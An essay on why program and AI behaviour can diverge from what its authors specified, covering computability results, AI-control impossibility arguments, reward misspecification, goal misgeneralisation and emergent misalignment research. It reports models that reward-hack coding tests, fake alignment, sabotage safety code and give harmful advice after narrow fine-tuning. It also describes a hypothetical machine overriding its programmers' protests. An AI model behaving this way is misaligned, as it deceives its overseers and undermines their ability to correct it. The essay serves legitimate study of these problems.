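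In larger programs, the parts also interact. Bertram Raphael's question-answering program of 1964 searched the statements users had already typed to decide whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". After "a chain is part of a bicycle" and "John owns a chain", it correctly read "Dick has a chain" as a statement about ownership. If "Dick has a chain" had come before "John owns a chain", the program would have misread it. Raphael wrote every rule, but the reading depended on the order in which other people typed their statements. Minsky compares a routine like this to a court that the rest of the program consults in doubtful cases. A large program has many such routines that call on one another, and its author has only a sketchy idea of when each will run.

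Programmers then patch programs they don't fully understand. Minsky describes a program by Warren Teitelman for the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals eat the missionaries wherever they outnumber them. The first version let missionaries get eaten. Teitelman added "advice" that, whenever there were missionaries on both banks, rejected any move leaving unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on either bank. He could add it without knowing much about how the program measured progress. The advice works only because the two groups are the same size, an assumption it doesn't state, and an earlier patch might stop the program from ever reaching it. When a program grows this way, Minsky writes, its programmer "begins to hope instead of know". Once several people are adding patches, "There isn't any one programmer",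 so nobody can say that the program does only what its programmer told it to do.

In August 2012, a trading system at the firm Knight Capital failed in this way and lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an accident Fox (2024) mentions in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, later found that engineers had reused a software switch that once activated an obsolete trading routine, and that a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server, the switch started the old routine, which sent out orders without stopping. While trying to fix the fault, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Every server was executing its instructions. Like Wiener's patient, the staff could intervene but did not understand what was happening.

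Minsky was not alarmed. He argues that vague ideas can go into programs, because a programmer usually has a range of results in mind and would be happy with any of them. On this view, a surprise within that range does no harm and may be the reason for writing the program. He admits that keeping a program's behaviour exactly within the range may be very hard. He compares the computer to a violin, which sounds terrible until somebody learns to play it.

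### How much behaviour a few lines can hold

The size of the gap is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a welfare office decides claims from a form with 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to fill in the form, so the program's behaviour is a table with that many entries, each either "accept" or "refuse". A clerk who read one entry a second for eight hours a day would need more than seven working weeks to get through it. The program could be three lines long:

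1. Refuse anyone who has savings.
2. Otherwise, accept anyone who is caring for a child.
3. Otherwise, accept anyone with at least six yeses among the other 18 answers.

The program refuses a claimant who has savings and is caring for a child, but it would accept her if the author had put the rule about children before the rule about savings. A quarter of all possible forms describe claimants in both situations, so swapping two short lines changes the decision on 262,144 forms. The author may never have thought about the order.

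Testing covers only a small part of the table. If the office checks 1,000 forms by hand and the program gets them all right, 1,047,576 entries remain unchecked. The tests underdetermine the table, since 2^1,047,576 different tables would have passed them. A computer could print every entry for 20 questions in moments, but this becomes impractical as inputs grow. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all.

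A program is hard to predict when nobody can work out the entries in its table from its text without running it. A long table does not by itself make a program hard to predict. The rule "accept anyone who answered yes to question 1" has a table just as long, and anybody can predict every entry.

Counting also shows why a short specification might not capture what people want. There are 2^1,048,576 possible tables for the 20 questions but fewer than 2^8,001 programs of up to 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, so almost every table has no short program. If the office's real wishes included thousands of exceptions with no pattern, no short text could match those wishes, however carefully it was written. Human wishes are surely more regular than a table filled in at random, so the count does not rule out a short description of them, but nothing guarantees that one exists.

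### Ten rules and 47 million steps

A program's behaviour can be hard to predict even when it takes no input. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game called the busy beaver, played with Turing machines, the idealised computers that Turing had described in 1936. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. It is always in one of a few states, and for each combination of state and symbol a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The goal is to find the machine with a given number of states that runs longest on a tape of zeros before halting. The longest runs for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps.

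In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine with five states:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
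| E | write 1, move right, halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

The ten rules carry about 44 bits of information, less than six characters of ordinary text. The first steps are easy to trace by hand. The machine starts in state A, writes four 1s in its first four steps, and erases two of them in the next three. After 15 steps there are six 1s in a row and the machine is back in state A, on the empty cell to their left, but it does not halt until it has taken 47,176,870 steps.

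Pascal Michel, a mathematician, worked out what happens in between. Whenever the machine is in state A just to the left of a row of n 1s on an otherwise empty tape, its future depends on the remainder when n is divided by 3. Write k for the whole number of times that 3 goes into n. If the remainder is 0, the machine eventually produces a row of 5k + 6 in place of the old one. If it is 1, the new row has 5k + 9. If it is 2, the machine soon halts. Starting from an empty tape, the lengths are

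0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1584, 2646, 4416, 7366, 12284.

The last of these is the first to leave a remainder of 2. No rule in the table mentions division or the number 3, but the halting time depends on both.

A modern computer can run the machine to the end in about a second. Proving that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting was much harder. Each of the ten rules has 21 options (two symbols, two directions and five next states, or halting), which gives 21¹⁰ tables, or nearly 17 trillion. The proof had to show that every one of them either halts within 47,176,870 steps or never halts. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed it in 2024, 35 years after Marxen and Buntrock's discovery, and a proof-checking program, Coq, verified it.

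Marxen and Buntrock were looking for extreme behaviour, whereas people who write payroll software try to make it easy to follow. The busy beaver is therefore an extreme example of the gap between specification and behaviour, and we can't infer the usual size of the gap from it.

### Questions that no program can answer about every program

Some machines are hard to analyse for a deeper reason. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. No program can do this correctly in every case, a result that goes back to Turing's 1936 paper.

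No program can take the text of any program, together with an input, and always report correctly whether that program would stop on that input. If such a program existed, called Halts, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary would take the text of a program and use Halts to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If Halts reported that it would stop, Contrary would loop forever, and if Halts reported that it would not, Contrary would stop. Run on its own text, Contrary would therefore do the opposite of what Halts reported, which contradicts the assumption that Halts is always correct.

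Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what a program computes. Suppose a program D could determine whether any given program doubles every number it receives. To find out whether some program P halts on an input x, we could write a program Q that takes a number n, runs P on x, ignores the result and returns 2n. Q doubles every number if P halts on x, and never returns anything if P doesn't. D's answer for Q would therefore show whether P halts on x, but no program can determine that for every P. Essentially the same construction works for any property of a program's outputs that some programs have and others lack.

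Both theorems are about methods that must work for every program, so they do not rule out answers about particular programs, or even about large families of them. For example, the busy beaver proof gives a complete test for machines with five states. If such a machine starts on an empty tape and has not halted after 47,176,870 steps, it never will. The halting theorem rules out a single program that could supply the corresponding number for every size of machine.

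Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, so a computer can also answer many useful questions about programs. It is easy to check whether a program's text contains a certain instruction, or whether the program stops within a million steps on a given input. The welfare program always stops, and a computer can print its whole table. Strictly speaking, the halting problem does not arise on a real computer, because its memory is finite. A program running on it without outside input must either stop or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself for ever, as the square-root program does when R comes back to 1. This helps little in practice, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 configurations.

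### From the theorems to AI control

Several authors have concluded from results like these that people cannot control advanced AI. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues considered containing a superintelligent machine with a procedure that checks in advance whether a program would harm people. They argued that, for any program P, one can build a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program causes the harm only if P halts, so a procedure that could always recognise harmful programs would solve the halting problem.

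Fox defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. If he is right, a superintelligent machine could not do the checking either, because the same theorems would apply to it.

Fox nevertheless rejects the general conclusion. He develops a separate formal theory of the traits people might want in a machine, such as being contained or moral, and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general determine whether such traits are decidable. This does not show that they are decidable, and he accepts that certainty may be logically impossible for some desires. But he thinks a proof may well be possible for particular kinds of system and particular desires, such as being able to switch the system off.

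A simpler reply accepts the construction by Alfonseca and colleagues, which shows that any checker must fail on some programs. A checker can still fail safely if it accepts a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless, and rejects everything else. It will reject many harmless programs, including some that nobody will ever manage to prove harmless, but it will never accept a harmful one, provided its definition of harm is right. Programmers already accept similar restrictions. If they use only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, every program they write is certain to stop, but they can't write some programs they might have wanted. Similarly, the proof of seL4 was possible because its developers designed the kernel with verification in mind.

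*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) makes the broadest case that controlling AI is impossible. Yampolskiy argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they put much work into solving it, but that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that AI control is solvable. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, because he expects that such a system will eventually be built and that people will get only one chance to control it. He holds that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's survival is at stake. He concludes that people can at best hope to make AI safer, but never completely safe.

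Yampolskiy is right to ask for an argument that control is possible, but the lack of one does not show that control is impossible. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that an impossibility claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. He also grants that engineers can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and that such a program is fully controllable, so the dispute is about how far this kind of success can extend. His standard is also higher than the argument needs, because people can often control a system, in the sense used here, without a proof covering every case. Engineers kept aircraft and power stations under control long before anyone could verify their software.

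A self-improving system is the hardest case for the safe checker because it keeps producing new programs, and nothing ensures that they will be easy to prove anything about. People could require a proof for each new version before it runs, but they would need enough control over the current version to stop it from running an unproved successor. They would also need a formal definition of harm for the proofs to use. The theorems assume such a definition, but nobody has written one. A trained model can be hard to prove anything about even if it does not improve itself, because nobody wrote its parameters with a proof in mind.

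## What changes when a program is produced by training

The argument's third premise is that training adds further steps between the author and the behaviour. An author chose each rule in the three-line program for welfare claims, so anyone surprised by a decision could find the rule that produced it in the text. If the office instead trains a model on 10,000 forms that its clerks decided in earlier years, there is no such rule to find, because nobody wrote one.

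### From a purpose to a set of numbers

The office wants support to reach the people who need it. Nobody can compute that from a form, so the office picks an objective function it can compute, such as how often the model agrees with the clerks. It also picks the data, including which years to use and whether to keep decisions overturned on appeal. Either choice can introduce something nobody wanted. If the clerks were too quick to refuse lodgers, a model scores higher by refusing lodgers too.

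Developers rarely train on the count of agreements, because a tiny change to the parameters usually flips no decisions. The count then stays the same and gives no indication of how to adjust the parameters. Developers use a smoother score instead. For each form, the model produces a probability of acceptance, and the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the clerk did. The penalty is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.61 when p is 0.01. The office is now minimising a penalty as a proxy for agreement with the clerks, which was already a proxy for support reaching the right people.

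The optimiser is the procedure that searches for parameters with a low penalty. It usually starts from random values, works out how the penalty would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a short way downhill:

new θ = old θ − η × slope of the penalty

Here η sets the size of the step. If the slope for some parameter is −2 and η is 0.1, that parameter goes up by 0.2. The optimiser repeats this thousands or millions of times. The developers choose the procedure, the step size, the number of parameters, how the model combines them, and when to stop. The optimiser determines the value of each parameter, and a large language model has billions of parameters.

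The result is still an ordinary program, with fixed numbers and arithmetic. Samuel could still say that people put in everything that comes out of it. But the office can print every parameter without finding one about savings, because there may not be one. The office will also use the model well outside its training data. The 10,000 forms cover less than 1% of the possible combinations of answers, and the model returns a decision for all the others.

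A trained program can fail to match the office's purpose for two reasons. The office may score the wrong thing, in which case it needs a better scoring rule. Or it may score the right thing, but on forms where several different programs get the same top score. It then needs forms on which those programs score differently, because a better scoring rule won't help.

### The broom that keeps pouring

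A wrong objective can look harmless. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk, Nate Soares borrows a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*. Soares was then director of the institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the workshop. Soares imagines that Mickey did this by writing a program with a simple score:

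- 1 if the cauldron is full
- 0 if the cauldron is empty

The program predicts the expected score of each available action and picks an action with a high one. Since the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full.

Soares finds two faults in this. First, Mickey left out most of what he cares about. A fuller list might give −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 if somebody dies, and +0.2 if the result is funny. Second, the program maximizes the expected score. Even when it puts the probability of a full cauldron at 99.9%, adding spare water can still raise the expected score, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

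The two faults can combine. Suppose, using invented figures, that one more bucket raises the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.95%, and adds one percentage point to the chance of a flood. The broom's expected score rises by 0.0005. On Mickey's fuller list, the extra risk of flooding subtracts 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is 200 times as much. The broom's score has no term for floods, so the broom pours. The job has no natural end even though the score can't exceed 1, because the probability never quite reaches 1.

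Mickey could prevent this flood by adding the term for floods, but he would still have to think of everything else on the list. Soares quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on the general pattern. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can set, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

The example assumes that using water and effort carries no penalty. If each bucket lowered the broom's score by 0.001 points, the broom would stop at 99.9%, because the next bucket would add only half that. Soares in effect grants this by describing a broom with extra resources lying around. A more serious limit is that the broom is not a trained model. It consults its score before every action, whereas in training the optimiser uses the score, and the finished model need not compute one. When the welfare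 model handles a new form, it applies the parameters set in training rather than optimising its agreement with the clerks. The broom therefore illustrates what a bad objective does to a system that searches for high scores while it runs, and whether training produces such systems is a separate question. Omissions matter in either case, though, because an objective doesn't steer a search, whether over parameters or actions, towards protecting what it leaves out.

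### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version of Russell's warning. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can give a robot an objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. The robot then changes the world step by step to increase the value of that objective.

Their illustration is a system that recommends posts. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model expresses by requiring that the squares of the four numbers add up to no more than 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers score the system on revenue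 and engagement quality only. Suppose it starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the total value rises at first, peaks at 20, and then falls below where it began. Anyone who watched only the first half would conclude that the score was a good measure of total value.

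As long as diversity is above its minimum, the system can raise its score by cutting diversity a little and using the freed attention to raise revenue. The score therefore can't reach its maximum until every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for any continuous score that rises with each attribute it mentions. Their main theorem adds that the person's welfare can fall below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The loss in the table is small because pushing diversity below zero would use attention rather than free it.

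The result depends on several assumptions. The person always prefers more of each attribute. All the attributes compete for one limited resource, so reducing any of them makes it possible to increase another. The objective never changes, and the robot eventually maximizes it. Finally, the world cannot keep changing forever in any direction and remain both possible and acceptable.

The assumption about competition is the most open to doubt. A page that loads faster may both bring in revenue and please users, and some unscored qualities improve along with the scored ones. The theorem also describes what happens eventually, without specifying when. A developer who stopped at the middle row of the table would have done very well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that propose limiting how hard a system optimises.

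Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid this problem. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the value gained from a small increase, divided by how much of the shared resource the increase uses. In the example this is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start, revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two about 0.07, so the designers picked the right pair. When all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the score is no longer useful. A person can get steady improvement by checking repeatedly and each time scoring the system on whichever attributes are then most sensitive. This requires a system that doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the intervals between checks, and leaves the person free to change the objective. If the system might waste resources, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is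 to switch it off at once.

Another solution is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. But somebody has to tell the robot which attributes those are, and nobody has listed them.

A complete list may not be possible. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives with contracts, which economists regard as routinely incomplete. Covering every contingency is too expensive or impossible, and some relevant information only arrives later. The parties often expect a court to fill in what they left out. The paper concludes that AI researchers should expect an objective to differ from what people want and design for that, instead of treating the difference as a drafting error.

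### A right objective that several programs fit

Suppose that in the office's 10,000 forms, all the claimants with savings owned homes and no other claimants did. The clerks refused them all because of their savings. A model that refuses savers and a model that refuses homeowners would get the same score, and no amount of further training on those forms could distinguish between them. The two models would give different results for a claimant who has savings but rents a flat.

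*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that two settings of a model's parameters can both do well on the training data and still behave differently on later data. Which one the developers get depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model's design and training procedure to produce some programs that fit the data rather than others.

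Training would be useless without inductive bias. Nearly all the tables of decisions that fit a sample of forms have no pattern outside that sample. Trained models usually do far better than a table picked at random from these, because the search tends to end at tables that follow a regular rule. Developers routinely rely on this tendency, but it is not part of the objective, and nothing ensures that the most regular rule is the one they meant.

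Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an example of this from a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that scores points. Software generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

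The reward was correct throughout, since it was for getting the coin in both training and the test. But "get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned identical rewards on every training level, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. An agent that fell into the first pit on every new level would also have failed, but this would be less worrying, because an agent that keeps its skills can do much more in pursuit of the wrong goal. The failure also differs from the broom's, because the CoinRun agent scores badly on the measure its developers trained it on, while the broom gets full marks as the workshop floods.

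To test whether the agent had learned to run to the wall or to the right, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The agent also contains a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the first. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. One training run with a correct reward had therefore given the two networks different stand-ins for the coin, moving right for the first and the wall for the critic.

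The researchers got the agent to go for the coin far more often by placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels. The welfare office could make a similar fix by adding some forms from tenants with savings. But in both cases someone has to suspect which two things coincide in the data, and the researchers knew because they had set up the coincidence themselves.

A summary figure can also make the failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent, trained with the coin always at the right, still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. An agent running to the right will often bump into a coin on the way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the paper suggests that the small difference may come only from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

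Language models can also infer a different rule from the one intended. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asked a user for two unknown values and then evaluated an expression. When Gopher was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. The examples fitted the rules "ask for whatever you don't know" and "always ask something first" equally well.

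### Narrow training and broad changes

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which they fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. In each of about 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, when asked about matters unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose as their main test. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

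*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two comparisons that make it hard to blame fine-tuning in general. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. In the second case the model learned to produce the same kind of flawed code, so the code alone cannot explain the change in the model's other behaviour.

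This result makes more sense as underdetermination. The training penalty measured only how closely the model's output matched the flawed code. A model that writes bad code but is otherwise unchanged fits those examples, and so does one that has become harmful in general, though nobody specified either. Including an innocent reason for the flaws in the request changes which of the two training is likely to produce.

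If that is right, developers should be able to change the outcome by changing the request but not the answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this first on something harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. They then trained it on the same answers with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When they removed that sentence after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

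They then applied the method to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example, and testing without it, greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three. The models still learned the narrow habit, so those trained on insecure code kept writing it. An instruction that described the flaws in the code also worked. A nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the flaws failed, which suggests that the instruction's meaning matters, not just the presence of extra text.

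Tan and colleagues think that an instruction to show a trait makes training examples of that trait less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure on the optimiser to change the model's behaviour in general. They don't claim that this is the full explanation. One of their results also suggests that the method is not a complete cure. Adding "You write insecure code" at test time could bring the broad misalignment back, although that sentence never appeared in training and is only about programming.

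Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in four other settings, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one setting, they trained a small model on maths problems where the user proposes a solution and the assistant praises it and agrees. The user was always right, so "agree when the user is right" and "agree with the user" fitted the training data equally well, and the model came to confirm wrong solutions too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" lost much of the benefit.

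A developer can therefore steer training with a sentence, without changing the objective or the answers. But the data, the objective and the two sentences weren't enough to predict which sentence would work better. As a rule of thumb, Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that, before training, most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. In the settings where they could measure it, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for a base model that didn't already follow instructions.

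### How often training misses

Still, training mostly works, which is why people use it. Soares observes that writing down by hand what a cat looks like is hopeless, but setting up a system that learns to recognise one is not very hard. He considers it plausible that a system could learn what people value in the same way. If so, the extra steps that training adds can bring behaviour closer to the purpose. The engineers with the traffic lights had no good set of rules to give up when they adopted a proxy.

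Developers also don't have to understand the parameters to know how well a model does. Suppose the welfare office sets aside 1,000 randomly chosen forms, trains a model on the rest, and finds that it disagrees with the clerks on 30 of the 1,000. The office can then use ordinary statistics to estimate that the model will disagree with the clerks on about 2% to 4% of further forms. This holds no matter how many other programs would have fitted the training data, and it answers much of the worry about untested entries in the table. But it works only if the new claimants resemble the old ones and agreement with the clerks is what the office wants. CoinRun fails the first condition, and the recommendation system fails the second.

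Emergent misalignment also looks less general the more closely researchers examine it. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two smaller models on each of three sets of bad advice. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18% with a margin of 8 points. The researchers attributed the low number to the ordinary chat data they had mixed into the training, which commercial developers also use in large amounts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds the effect brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples first seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this result depended largely on a difference in answer length between the good and bad examples.

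In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took the internal activity that a question produces in a model before the harmful training and measured its distance from the average for the training data. After the training, the model tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were closer to that average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. The same content also did far less damage when written as code than as advice, and changing the format cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average.

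These results count against treating the effects of training as random, and Li and colleagues are right that an effect can surprise people and still follow rules. Their method somewhat inflates the correlation, because they averaged answers over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. A developer would also have to think of the question before measuring its distance from the data. If a change of format alone can halve the effect, the behaviour depends on features of the data that few people would think to specify.

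These results are limited evidence about typical models, because the experimenters deliberately chose training data that were bad, or at least odd. The results show that narrow training can change behaviour broadly, but not how often ordinary training does so. The closest thing to an ordinary case is the set of controls that Domingues and colleagues ran. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect. For twelve of these datasets, they also trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no increase in misalignment. However, they trained each model only once per dataset, so the study can't show how much the results depend on chance. Domingues and colleagues also warn that published rates vary with the test questions, the model that grades the answers, and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned, so the 20% for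 GPT-4o and the 18% for the smaller model are not comparable.

A study from November 2025 came closer to commercial practice. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own production training. They had first given it descriptions of ways to cheat on such tasks, in extra documents or a prompt, and it learned to pass the tests without doing the work. It also began to behave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, and sometimes pretended to go along with its safety training. When given safety research to work on, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.

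Here the two kinds of failure occurred together. The tests were a faulty objective because cheating could satisfy them, and the cheating did not determine what sort of model the training would produce. Rewording the training prompt helped again. When the researchers added a line that made cheating acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports related experiments with reinforcement learning. Attaching a set of instructions to every test question raised misalignment in all the models. The increase was largest in models trained without any countermeasure and very small in those whose training prompts had been reworded.

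The study by MacDiarmid and colleagues shows how an ordinary check can miss misalignment, although it doesn't show how often a model would become misaligned unaided, because they gave the model information on how to cheat. They then gave the misaligned model standard safety training, which uses prompts like those in a chat. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved on tasks that involved using software tools. Because the tests covered the same kind of situation as the safety training, good results on them were weak evidence of how the model would behave on other tasks. Safety training on a wider variety of prompts worked better, much as putting the coin in a different place in a few training levels had helped in CoinRun.

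## Whether instructions in ordinary language close the gap

Mickey's broom flooded the workshop because its score depended only on the cauldron. A language model asked to fill the cauldron will normally assume that the floor should stay dry. If machines fill in what people leave out, nobody has to write an exact specification, and the argument that AI is hard to control loses much of its force. This is the strongest objection to the argument, and anyone with a chatbot can test it.

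The objection combines the claim that a system can work out what people mean with the claim that it will act on that understanding. Much of the dispute is about whether evidence for one claim is also evidence for the other.

### The burning building

People usually raise this objection against a thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007). Someone in a wheelchair, whose mother is inside a burning building, owns an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. The Pump doesn't understand English, so its owner identifies the mother with a photograph and sets the device to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

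Each patch prevents one disaster and leaves the others possible. The owner wants the mother alive, unburnt and not terrified, and would accept the death of the family dog to save her but would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky thinks a finite text could describe all the judgements the owner would make, because a brain is finite, but the text would be long. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

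The Pump has no standards except the one its owner enters. A fire crew given the same badly worded request would carry the mother out, because the crew already shares most of the owner's standards. The objection is, in effect, that language models now resemble the fire crew.

### Barnett's case from GPT-4

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, is well on the way to solving what he calls the value identification problem. The problem is to produce a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as accurately as an ordinary person would. People must be able to consult it because a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and does what he intended, even where his literal words would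 allow something else.

Barnett argues that people will soon be able to ask a successor of GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and use its answer as the score. The owner of the Outcome Pump could then score outcomes by the model's rating instead of by distance, and the model would presumably rate an explosion very low.

Soares's talk about the broom treated choosing an objective and getting a system to pursue it as separate tasks. In the post, Barnett infers that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected both to be hard. If one has turned out easier, he says, they should be more optimistic. Yudkowsky replied under the post that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of, but that he thinks it is hard to shape what a system prefers. In a note he added to his essay in 2024, he says the complexity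 of human values matters because it affects how much has to get into a system's preferences.

Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that anyone has completely solved value identification. He quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's, on the other side of the debate, who admits that neither of them expected language abilities like GPT-4's so early.

One reader suggested that the remaining disagreement was about how long a description of human values has to be. If it has to be long, training is unlikely to arrive at those values by chance. But a program can now contain a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his view. An opponent answered that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks that helps much with alignment. Others found the comparison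 unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a system could consult a built-in language model at every step.

A better reason for doubt is that when a planner uses a model's judgments as a score, its search can find the model's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a model badly overrates one plan in 10,000. Someone who asks it about a dozen plans will probably never notice. A planner that searches a million plans will find about 100 that the model overrates, and because it picks the plan with the highest rating, it may well pick one of those. Barnett expects supervisors to cope, since checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one and other AI tools can help. He may be right for many tasks, but GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary questions don't show that he is.

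### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Loosemore had attacked the same kind of story years earlier in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. In one of his examples, people tell a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. The machine is intelligent enough to know that its reasoning can go wrong and that this plan looks like such an error, but it goes ahead despite its programmers' protests because it treats its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a machine with such a fundamental contradiction would have made similar mistakes throughout its development, and so would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

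Loosemore also defends a safeguard he calls checking code, which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers now say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and warned that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains. Loosemore replies that the machine would have to consult the programmers about the rewiring too, and that designers could easily rank consultation above efficiency.

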